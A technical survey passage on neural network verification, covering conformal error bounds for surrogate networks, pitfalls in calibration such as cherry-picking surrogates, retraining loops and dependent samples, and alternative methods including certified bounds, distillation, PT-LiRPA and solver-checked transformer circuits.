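The rank argument requires only that the scores be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but so are cards from a shuffled deck, which are not independent. If the first card is an ace, the second is less likely to be one, yet before the deal every position has the same chance of holding an ace. An engineer with 10,000 recorded images can likewise shuffle them, calibrate on the first 8,000 and apply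 the rank argument to one of the rest. The binomial formula for confidence requires the stronger assumption that the draws are independent.

The simplest way to keep the scores exchangeable is to fix the surrogate g, the centres, the scales and any projection before drawing the calibration inputs. It doesn't matter how the engineer arrived at them. Hashemi and colleagues allow the training inputs to come from a different distribution than the calibration inputs, although in practice they use W for both because this makes the surrogate more accurate.

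Their clipping block shows how badly a projection can go wrong if it depends on the calibration data. Suppose an engineer adds the calibration outputs to the block's convex hull and uses no compression. The block then leaves every calibration output unchanged, so all the calibration errors are zero, and so is the bound. A new output satisfies this bound only if it is also inside the hull. If all the inputs come from W, the probability that the new output is outside equals, by symmetry, the expected share of outputs that are corners of the hull. With thousands of dimensions, nearly all the outputs are probably corners, so a bound with a nominal coverage of 99.9% would hold for almost no new outputs.

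### Choosing the best of several surrogates

Suppose an engineer trains K surrogates, computes a bound for each from the same calibration set and reports the smallest. Yang and Kuchibhotla (2021), in *Finite-sample Efficient Conformal Prediction*, call this a form of cherry-picking. Each bound is valid on its own, but the smallest probably belongs to a surrogate that happened to have unusually small errors on the calibration inputs.

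The size of the effect is easy to calculate when the surrogates are equally good and their errors are unrelated. With 19 calibration inputs and the 18th score, as in the two-output example, one bound has coverage above c with probability 1 − 19c¹⁸ + 18c¹⁹. The smallest bound has coverage above c only if all K bounds do, so its average coverage is

∫ (1 − 19c¹⁸ + 18c¹⁹)^K dc, from c = 0 to 1.

| Surrogates compared | Average coverage of the smallest bound |
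|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 86% |
| 10 | 78% |
| 100 | 68% |

Real surrogates of the same network tend to fail on the same inputs, which makes the loss of coverage smaller. Liang, Zhu and Barber (2024), in *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection*, measured this loss in simulations with 100 calibration points and a 90% target. Each candidate was a regression model that used a random tenth of 300 input variables. In one set of runs, the narrowest interval had 89.0% coverage with two candidates, 84.1% with 200 and 82.3% with 800. Coverage rose again to 85.0% with 1,600 candidates, perhaps because one model was clearly better than the rest and luck mattered less. With 200 candidates, more calibration data raised coverage from 80.2% with 50 points to 88.7% with 600.

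The simplest remedy is to choose the surrogate on one set of inputs and calibrate it on another. Liang and colleagues consider this a serious drawback when data are limited, because each set is smaller. In the run with 200 candidates, splitting the data restored coverage to 90%, but the intervals were 10% wider than those of the best single model. For neural network surrogates, a separate calibration set usually requires only more computing time, since the engineer can draw new inputs and run f on them.

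Correcting for the number of candidate surrogates also works if they all exist before calibration. By the union bound, if each of K bounds misses its target coverage with probability at most β/K, all of them reach it with confidence 1 − β. The engineer can then pick any candidate for any reason, even after seeing the calibration results. If the bound is the largest calibration score, 99.9% coverage at 95% confidence requires 2,995 calibration inputs for one surrogate, 7,598 for a hundred and 9,899 for a thousand.

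Liang and colleagues' own method, ModSel-CP, restores the symmetry by including the new point in the selection. Since its true output is unknown, the method considers every possible value, asks which model it would have selected with that value included, and keeps the values that fit. For a single output and absolute errors, this nearly always reduces to a simple rule:

1. Find the smallest bound, as before.
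2. Keep every model whose score one rank lower is no larger than that bound.
3. Put an interval of that half-width around each of these models' predictions, and take the union.

With 200 candidates, coverage was 90.9% and the sets were 6% wider than those of the best single model. In verification, the rule would require a reachable set for every surrogate that is nearly as good as the best one. Drawing a second calibration set would probably take less computation. *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (Hegazy, Aolaritei and colleagues, 2025) proposes another correction, based on the stability of the selection rule.

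### Loops that retrain until the bound is small enough

Each result in a retraining loop influences the next attempt, so the surrogates don't all exist in advance. Geng and colleagues use such a loop to train their small controllers. The algorithm trains a surrogate for each region of starting states, calibrates it and compares the bound with a threshold. If the bound is too large, the algorithm halves the permitted training error and splits the region at the midpoint of every dimension. If the bound is small enough but the verifier still can't prove safety, the algorithm halves the limit on the surrogate's Lipschitz constant instead.

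Reusing the old samples after a split would be a problem because they have already influenced where the boundaries lie and because there are too few of them. Splitting a pendulum region into four parts leaves about 15 of the original 60 samples in each, but a finite bound with 95% coverage needs at least 19.

The published algorithm draws new starting states every time it computes a bound. It stops when computing resources run out, rather than when the bounds pass, and returns the latest bounds. If the engineer fixes the number of rounds in advance, these are ordinary conformal bounds, because earlier rounds affected only the surrogates and the regions. It is less clear how the experiments worked. Geng and colleagues report 3,840 sampled trajectories for the pendulum, which is exactly 60 for each of 64 regions, enough for only one round.

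Fresh samples are not enough if the engineer stops as soon as the bound passes. Suppose that 10% of starting states have scores above the threshold and that retraining doesn't help. The third-highest of 60 scores is below the threshold if at most two of the 60 sampled states are among those 10%, which happens with probability 5.3%. Over 20 rounds, the chance that at least one passes is 66%. The loop would then stop with a bound that covers less than 90% of starting states instead of the target 95%.

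The engineer can avoid this by computing the final bound on a calibration set that no earlier round has used and reporting the result, whatever it is. Each set can be used this way only once, because if the engineer dislikes the bound and goes back to training, that set has influenced the decision to retrain.

Another solution is to divide the allowed failure probability β between rounds. The engineer draws fresh inputs each round and allows the first bound to miss its target coverage with probability β/2, the second with β/4, the third with β/8, and so on. These add up to less than β, so the engineer can stop whenever a bound looks good. For 99.9% coverage at 95% overall confidence, the first round takes 3,688 inputs if the largest score is the bound, and each later round takes about 693 more than the last.

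### Many bounds at once

Even without selection, individually reliable bounds can be unreliable as a group. Each of Geng and colleagues' 64 pendulum bounds reaches 95% coverage with only about 58% confidence. Because the calibration sets are independent, the probability that all 64 reach it is 0.58⁶⁴, or about 1 in 10¹⁵. On average, about 27 of them have less than 95% coverage.

| Samples per region | Score used | Confidence for one region | Confidence for all 64 |
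|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 58th | 58% | about 10⁻¹³% |
| 60 | Largest | 95.4% | 5% |
| 140 | Largest | 99.92% | 95% |
| 226 | Third-largest | 99.92% | 95% |

Using the largest score among 140 samples in each region therefore gives all 64 bounds at once with 95% confidence. This takes 8,960 trajectories instead of 3,840. The number of samples needed per region grows slowly with the number of regions, and the 625 cartpole regions would need 184 each. With only 60 samples per region, the largest scores give about 89% coverage in all 64 regions at the same confidence.

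Geng and colleagues argue in their safety proof that the 95% probability carries over to all regions because the regions are independent. But the probabilities of independent statements multiply, so if 64 such statements are each true with probability 95%, the chance that all of them are true is only about 4%.

For a machine that starts in a random region, only the average coverage matters. If all 64 regions are equally likely, this average has an expected value of 95.1% and a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points between calibrations. But the worst region would typically have coverage of about 87%, and someone may use the machine there every day. An engineer who publishes a map of safe regions therefore needs a guarantee that holds for all of them at once.

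Averages are also affected little in segmentation, where Hashemi and colleagues report the mean robustness value over 200 images. If every image's bound has at least 99.8% coverage, the average percentage of pixels that keep their labels under random perturbations is at most 0.2 percentage points below the reported mean. The guarantee would be much weaker for a claim that the robust pixels in all 200 images keep their labels at once. Even with 99.9% coverage for each image, the union bound guarantees only an 80% chance that all 200 outputs stay inside their bounds when each image is randomly perturbed once.

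### Reusing one image's bound on another

A bound computed on one street scene isn't guaranteed to hold for the next, so each image has to be calibrated separately, which takes time. The calibration inputs are perturbed versions of the first image. If no perturbed version of one image is also a perturbed version of the other, the total variation distance between the two distributions is 1, and a correction for a limited shift can't help.

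An engineer who wants one bound for many images has to draw a new random image and a random perturbation for each calibration input. The bound then covers most such pairs. The surrogate and the scales have to be the same for all images or follow a rule fixed beforehand. Coverage is an average over images, so a bound with 99.9% coverage could fail on every perturbation of one image in a thousand.

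Taking many perturbations of a few images does not give the same guarantee as taking the same number of independent samples. Suppose an engineer gets 8,000 scores from 200 random images with 40 perturbations each, and uses the second-highest score as the bound. If the scores were independent, the chance of coverage below 99.9% would be 0.3%. But suppose the surrogate is poor on one image in a hundred, whatever the perturbation. There is a 13% chance that the 200 images include none of these, and the bound then fails on about 1% of new inputs, ten times the permitted rate.

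To avoid overstating the evidence, the engineer can count each image as one sample and use its highest score over the 40 perturbations. If the bound is set to the largest of these 200 scores, then with 95% confidence, all 40 random perturbations of a new image will stay within it with 98.5% probability.

### Time steps within one trajectory

Consecutive states of a machine are closely related, so a surrogate that steers too far left at one moment probably still does a moment later. Geng and colleagues therefore compute only one score per trajectory, which gives 60 scores for each pendulum region.

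Counting the 30 steps of each trajectory separately would give 1,800 scores, but if each trajectory had the same error at every step, there would be only 60 different values. If an engineer used the largest score as the bound and treated all 1,800 as independent, they would calculate about a 1 in 70 million chance that coverage is below 99%. In this extreme case, the true chance is 0.99⁶⁰, or 55%. Covering 99% of time steps is also a weaker claim than covering 99% of trajectories, because the 1% of steps that fail could be spread across up to 30% of the 30-step trajectories.

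Sometimes there is only one long recording. *Split Conformal Prediction for Dependent Data* (2022) proves coverage guarantees for such data if the process is stationary (its statistical behaviour doesn't change over time) and the dependence between past and future fades as the gap between them grows. General results for non-exchangeable data are less useful here. *Predictive inference for time series* (2025) points out that one such result depends on how much the data's distribution changes when the last point is swapped with an earlier one. In a time series this change can be large, because the swap separates neighbouring points.

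Geng and colleagues suggest time-series methods to relax their assumption of independent samples. These methods are better suited to a vehicle that drives for hours in steady conditions than to a pendulum that swings up and then balances. The pendulum's motion is not stationary, because its early steps differ systematically from its later ones. When an engineer can restart a simulator at will, sampling independent trajectories is simpler and requires no assumption about how quickly dependence fades.

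### What to publish with a bound

Most of these mistakes are invisible in the final number. To let others check the guarantee, an engineer should publish:

- The input set and the sampling distribution W, including whether they cover one image, one region or a whole population.
- What counts as one sample: an input, an image or a trajectory.
- Which data determined the surrogate, centres, scales and projection, and whether all of these were final before calibration.
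- The number of calibration samples and the rank, with the resulting coverage and confidence. Anyone can recalculate the confidence from the other three numbers.
- Every surrogate, training round and random seed that the engineer calibrated and rejected, and the rule for stopping.
- How many bounds the conclusion relies on, and whether the stated confidence applies to each or to all of them together.
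- The surrogate and the bound themselves, with access to the large network.

The last item lets an outsider test the published bound without relying on the engineer's account of the other items. If the outsider draws 2,995 fresh inputs from W and no error exceeds the bound, then the bound has at least 99.9% coverage with 95% confidence, however many surrogates the engineer tried first.

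## Other ways to get a guarantee for the large network

An outsider who can run f on fresh inputs to check someone's error bound could instead test the property directly, without a surrogate, and get the same kind of guarantee with less work. Using a surrogate therefore needs a justification beyond the guarantee. Some methods guarantee the property for every input, but they need the network's weights or a formula for the network, and so far they have worked only on networks that are small or have few inputs.

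### Testing the property directly

Lindemann and colleagues describe the direct test. It needs a margin ρ(x), a number that is positive only if f has the property at x. For "cat beats dog", the margin is f_cat(x) − f_dog(x). Margins can be combined: the smaller of two is positive when both properties hold, and the larger is positive when at least one does. The test has four steps:

1. Draw m random inputs from W and run f on each.
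2. Give each input the score R = −ρ(x).
3. Sort the scores and take R_ℓ, with the rank ℓ chosen in advance as before.
4. If R_ℓ is negative, conclude that the property holds for at least 1 − ε of random inputs. Otherwise the test is inconclusive.

An R_ℓ of −0.3 supports the stronger conclusion that the margin is at least 0.3 for that share of inputs. If the result is inconclusive, the engineer can reverse the sign of the score and test whether the property fails on most inputs.

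In Lindemann and colleagues' example, a network predicts where a robot will be ten time steps later, and the property is that the prediction lies inside a given circle. At 95% coverage, the average R_ℓ over 500 repetitions was −0.51 with 100 calibration inputs and −0.81 with 1,000, so the margin was wider with the larger sample.

The usual rank guarantees coverage only on average, so a property can pass the test even when its true coverage is too low. For example, if a property fails on 20% of inputs, a test for 90% coverage with 19 inputs and rank 18 still passes 8% of the time. Choosing the rank from the binomial sum limits how often this happens.

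### What a surrogate adds

For a single property, a surrogate cannot improve on the direct test. If the surrogate method succeeds, the property holds throughout the inflated set G ⊕ Q. At least ℓ of the calibration inputs have errors inside Q, so their outputs f(x) are in G ⊕ Q and have positive margins. The direct test on the same inputs, with the same rank, therefore also passes.

The direct test can pass even when the verdict is "unknown". In the earlier example with half-widths of 0.50 for both outputs, the verdict was "unknown" because the score ranges overlapped. But "cat" could still have had the higher score on all 19 calibration inputs, and the direct test would then have passed.

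An engineer can test a thousand known properties together by using the smallest of their margins, without drawing more inputs, so the earlier argument that one output set can serve many properties matters less than it seems. A set is still needed for properties that aren't known in advance, and for a control-system verifier that has to compute the next states. But a plain box around the outputs of f is also a set, so a surrogate is worthwhile only if it makes the set tighter.

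The evidence on tightness is mixed. Hashemi and colleagues' surrogate gave tighter bounds than a box on a 784-input network but not on HRNetV2. In Geng and colleagues' control problems, only the trajectory approach consistently gave tighter bounds than the purely conformal baseline.

A better argument for surrogates is that they can show where failures are likely. The direct test gives one result for everything it samples. Geng and colleagues had 60 calibration trajectories for each 625-cell pendulum region. Testing every cell directly, at 95% coverage and 95% confidence, would take 59 trajectories per cell, or 36,875 per region. With a surrogate, the verifier can give a separate result for each cell without running f again. These results can guide the search for failures, but they are not guarantees for individual cells.

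Surrogates can also help when conditions change. In Huang and colleagues' linear system, bounds on the prediction error still held under a new controller, while a box around the states did not.

An engineer with one fixed property and one fixed sampling distribution should therefore use the direct test.

### Proving the error bound for every input

Some methods prove a bound on the approximation error instead of estimating it. Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, prove that

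|f_k(x) − g_k(x)| ≤ δ for every output k and every x in a bounded region.

This is the strong condition that Fan and colleagues considered hard to obtain. In most of the tests, f is a formula for how a physical system moves and g is a neural network that imitates it. The method works as follows:

1. Divide the region into boxes.
2. In each box, replace f with a linear function plus an interval that provably contains the remaining difference.
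3. Ask the verifier Marabou whether g can be δ or more away from any value that this band allows.
4. If it can't, the box is certified. If it can, Marabou returns an input on which to run f and g. An actual error above δ is a genuine counterexample. Otherwise the band was too wide, and the method splits the box in two and tries again.

Suppose f(x) = x² and g(x) = x for x between 0 and 1. Expanding f around the midpoint gives the linear function x − 0.25 plus a remainder of (x − 0.5)², which is between 0 and 0.25. So f lies between x − 0.25 and x, which proves that the error never exceeds 0.25. Halving the width of the box cuts the maximum remainder to a quarter, which is why splitting helps.

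Mathiesen and colleagues certified ten networks with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, each in under 95 seconds on a desktop processor. The network that took longest to certify had seven input variables. The solver dReal, which earlier work used, exceeded its one-hour limit on eight of the ten.

In the compression test, f is a neural network with 4,205,571 parameters that had learned the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaotic motion with three variables. A network with 66,947 parameters was trained to imitate it. The proof that their outputs never differ by more than 0.6 used about 3.5 million boxes and took 89 hours and 13 minutes. A ReLU network has no smooth formula, so the linear bounds came from CROWN, the method that α,β-CROWN builds on.

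This network is large by the standards of exact error bounds, but it has only three inputs. A grid with 150 divisions along each of three axes has about 3.4 million boxes. Halving the range of each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image would give 2³⁰⁷² boxes, a 925-digit number. The method avoids some of this growth by splitting only where f is strongly curved, but it would still be far from able to handle perturbations of a whole image.

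When a proof fails, the method can still show where g is reliable. Mathiesen and colleagues tested a network that predicted the next 50 states of a simple system with a low average error. They certified an error of at most 0.1 on 99.03% of the input region and found 29 counterexamples elsewhere. A conformal bound with 99% coverage would have allowed a similar share of exceptions without showing the engineer where they were.

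A proved bound would also fix the control guarantee that failed earlier. If the surrogate's action is within δ of the large network's action in every state, a verifier can treat the difference as a bounded disturbance. The resulting tube contains the trajectories from all starting states, not just from most randomly drawn ones.

### Comparing a teacher and a student

Knowledge distillation trains a small "student" network to reproduce the outputs of a large "teacher". The two are approximately bisimilar with precision δ if their outputs differ by at most δ on every input in a given set. *Approximate Bisimulation Relation Restoration for Neural Networks Based On Knowledge Distillation* (Chen, Mo and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to check and improve a student. An existing technique merges the two networks into one that outputs their difference, and NNV computes the reachable set of the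 merged network. The largest difference in the reachable set bounds the difference between student and teacher on every input in the given set.

If the bound is too large, the method finds inputs with large errors, corrects the student's target outputs there, and retrains the student. In the published test, this reduced the bound from 0.107 to 0.069. The teacher was a randomly generated network with two inputs, three hidden layers of 20 neurons each, and two outputs, for a total of fewer than a thousand parameters. The student had two hidden layers of five neurons each.

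The merged network contains all of f, so this method cannot help when f is too large for the verifier. It is more useful for someone who wants to deploy the student and needs to know that it behaves like a teacher they have already tested.

### Abstraction with proofs that software can check

Abstraction also verifies a smaller network, but builds it from the weights of f so that its output range contains f(x) for every input x. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to turn such a result into a proof that a separate program can check. One part of the proof shows that the smaller network has the property being verified, and the other shows that f has the property if the smaller network does.

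The tool CORA builds the smaller network by merging neurons with similar output ranges. Suppose two neurons have outputs in [0.9, 1.0] and [0.9, 1.1], and a neuron in the next layer multiplies them by 2 and −1. Together they contribute at least 2 × 0.9 − 1.1 = 0.7 and at most 2 × 1.0 − 0.9 = 1.1. CORA can delete both and add the interval [0.7, 1.1] to that neuron's input. Adding the interval is a Minkowski sum, as in the combination theorem, but this interval is computed from the weights and covers every input.

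If the smaller network seems to violate the property on some input, the tool runs f on that input. If f doesn't violate the property, the tool restores some detail to the smaller network and tries again. It produces a proof only after verification succeeds, because proofs can be very large. A proof's size depends on how many cases the verifier splits the problem into, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, so a smaller network should also have a shorter proof.

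Checkable proofs would protect against software bugs like those the verification contest has exposed. However, Elboher and colleagues describe this as work in progress and have not yet evaluated it, so no results yet show how large a network it can handle.

### Distillation with a statistical guarantee

In the workshop paper *Distillation Based Robustness Verification with PAC Guarantees*, Indri, Blohm and colleagues (2024) combine distillation with learning theory. They aim to verify global robustness, which covers the whole input space rather than the area around one image. The student learns to match the teacher's gradients so that it inherits the teacher's robustness, and a verifier then checks the student. They derive how many samples distillation needs for the result to carry over to the teacher. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", where "probably" refers to the confidence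 and "approximately" to the exceptions the guarantee allows.

If the same data both train the student and support the guarantee, the number of samples needed can become large, because the guarantee has to hold for every student that training might have produced. Chen and colleagues' student has 57 parameters, so if each is a 32-bit number, there are 2¹⁸²⁴ possible students. A union bound over all of them would require about 1.27 million samples for 99.9% agreement at 95% confidence, even if the student made no errors on those samples. With a separate calibration set, 2,995 are enough. The conformal method that Hashemi and colleagues published for segmentation networks the following year uses a separate set, so the number of calibration inputs does not depend on the size of the surrogate.

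### Sampling inside the network

Another compromise is to keep the verifier but give it sampled information. Tools such as CROWN replace each ReLU with straight lines above and below it. They need a range for the neuron's input, and a wider range leaves a larger gap between the lines. Proven ranges become looser from layer to layer. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) introduces PT-LiRPA, which replaces the proven ranges with the lowest and highest values observed on random inputs, widened by a correction.

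They illustrate it with a network that has two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons, and one output. In the second layer, one neuron's input has a proven upper limit of 28, although its true maximum is 22. The highest of 10,000 samples is 21.9, and the correction raises this to 22.28. The table shows the effect on the network's output.

| Method | Lowest output | Highest output |
|---|---|---|
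| Exact range | −33.0 | 18.9 |
| Simple interval arithmetic | −56 | 32 |
| CROWN | −42 | 24.3 |
| CROWN with sampled ranges (PT-LiRPA) | −34.9 | 24.3 |
| Sampling the output directly, with the correction | −34.0 | 18.83 |

Direct sampling comes closest to the exact range but slightly underestimates the highest output. PT-LiRPA gives a wider range because its linear bounds are conservative.

Looking inside the network can also reveal errors that sampled outputs miss. In the earlier one-neuron example, 8,000 random inputs often fail to activate the neuron, so its effect doesn't appear in the outputs. But the neuron's input would come very close to its threshold, and the correction would usually extend the estimated range past that threshold, so the verifier would allow for the error.

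PT-LiRPA has two guarantees. The weaker one covers a chosen share of random inputs, like a conformal bound, but requires separate samples for every neuron. For a network with 45,000 neurons, its formula requires about 69 million samples per neuron for 99% coverage at 99% confidence. The experiments use 350,000 samples in total and rely on the stronger guarantee, which is meant to cover every input.

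The stronger guarantee depends on extreme value theory, which estimates a maximum from the spacing of the largest samples. This works only if the values near the maximum follow a particular pattern and there are enough samples to see it. For example, a neuron might average the 784 pixels of a picture, with each pixel drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The highest average among 350,000 such pictures would be about 0.55, but the true maximum is 1, so estimating it would require extrapolating far beyond the samples.

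The stated confidence is also doubtful. If each end of each neuron's range fails with probability p, a union bound over m neurons gives a confidence of 1 − 2mp, which Marzari and colleagues set to at least 99%. With 1,024 neurons, p must be below 0.000005. But in their test of an MNIST network with layers this wide, the bounds became looser than those of α-CROWN, a refinement of CROWN, once p fell below 0.005. The reported bounds therefore seem unlikely to be both tight and 99% reliable. If the experiments used p = 0.01 for each neuron, as one of the paper's tests did, 2mp is above 20, so the union bound gives no guarantee.

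Marzari and colleagues added the method to α,β-CROWN and ran it on old contest benchmarks. On a residual network with 17 convolutional layers, the original tool left 6 of 24 properties undecided, and the modified one classified all six as robust. On a network with 45,000 neurons, the original left 2 of 72 undecided, and the modified one classified both as robust. The total time fell by about 70% on both benchmarks. However, the original tool gave no answers for these eight properties to compare against, so the results don't show how often the method is wrong.

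### Checking a surrogate for part of a transformer

Surrogates are also useful for checking explanations of how a network works. A circuit is a part of a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, that performs one task, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a quotation. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) tests whether a short program correctly describes such a circuit. Transformers are hard to analyze with a solver because they multiply unknown quantities together. Somani therefore trains a small ReLU network to imitate the circuit and uses a solver to search for any input on which the program and this surrogate disagree.

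The inputs come from a finite list, so one can compare the surrogate with the circuit on every input. If they always agree, and the solver finds no disagreement between the surrogate and the program, this gives a non-probabilistic guarantee that the program describes the circuit exactly on that list.

The solver proved one program correct for a bracket-counting task. Another program, for a quotation task, had matched all the examples in its dataset, but the solver found a short input on which the program output a double quotation mark while the circuit and the surrogate output a single quotation mark.

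Somani points out that the proof is about the surrogate, or the finite list of the circuit's answers, rather than the original neural computation. The earlier objection to surrogates applies here too, since anyone who has already run the circuit on every input can compare its answers with the program's directly.

Instead of using a surrogate, Somani modified a model the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Somani removed its normalisation layers, replaced two attention heads (components that move information between words) with programs, and adjusted only the weights with which those heads read and write information. The final circuit has three connections and needs only one of the two programs. The verifier took 67 seconds to check it on 1,280 prompts and proved, among other things, that the circuit chooses the right quotation mark on all of them and that small changes to its final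 internal values don't alter the choice. These results cover only the modified model on those prompts, and the solver found a counterexample outside the list.

### What each method needs and covers

| Method | Needed from the network's owner | Needed from the engineer | Inputs covered | How cost grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate with a conformal bound | Runs of f | A surrogate with a known reachable set | Most random inputs | About 1/ε runs of f, plus verification of the surrogate |
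| Direct conformal test | Runs of f | A margin for the property | Most random inputs | About 1/ε runs of f |
| Certified error bound | A formula, weights or other source of proven linear bounds | A surrogate | Every input in the certified boxes | Up to exponentially with the number of inputs that vary |
| Approximate bisimulation | Weights | A student network | Every input in the set | At least as hard as computing a reachable set for f |
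| Abstraction with proofs | Weights | A rule for merging neurons | Every input in the set | Up to exponentially with the size of the smaller network |
| PAC distillation | Outputs and gradients | A student that a verifier can handle | All but a small share, with high confidence | With the samples for distillation, plus verification of the student |
| PT-LiRPA | Weights | Random inputs and an allowed failure probability | Every input, if the extreme-value assumptions hold | With samples × network size, plus any splitting into cases |
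| Solver-checked circuit surrogate | The circuit's answers | A surrogate and a candidate program | Every input on a finite list | With the length of the list, plus solver time |
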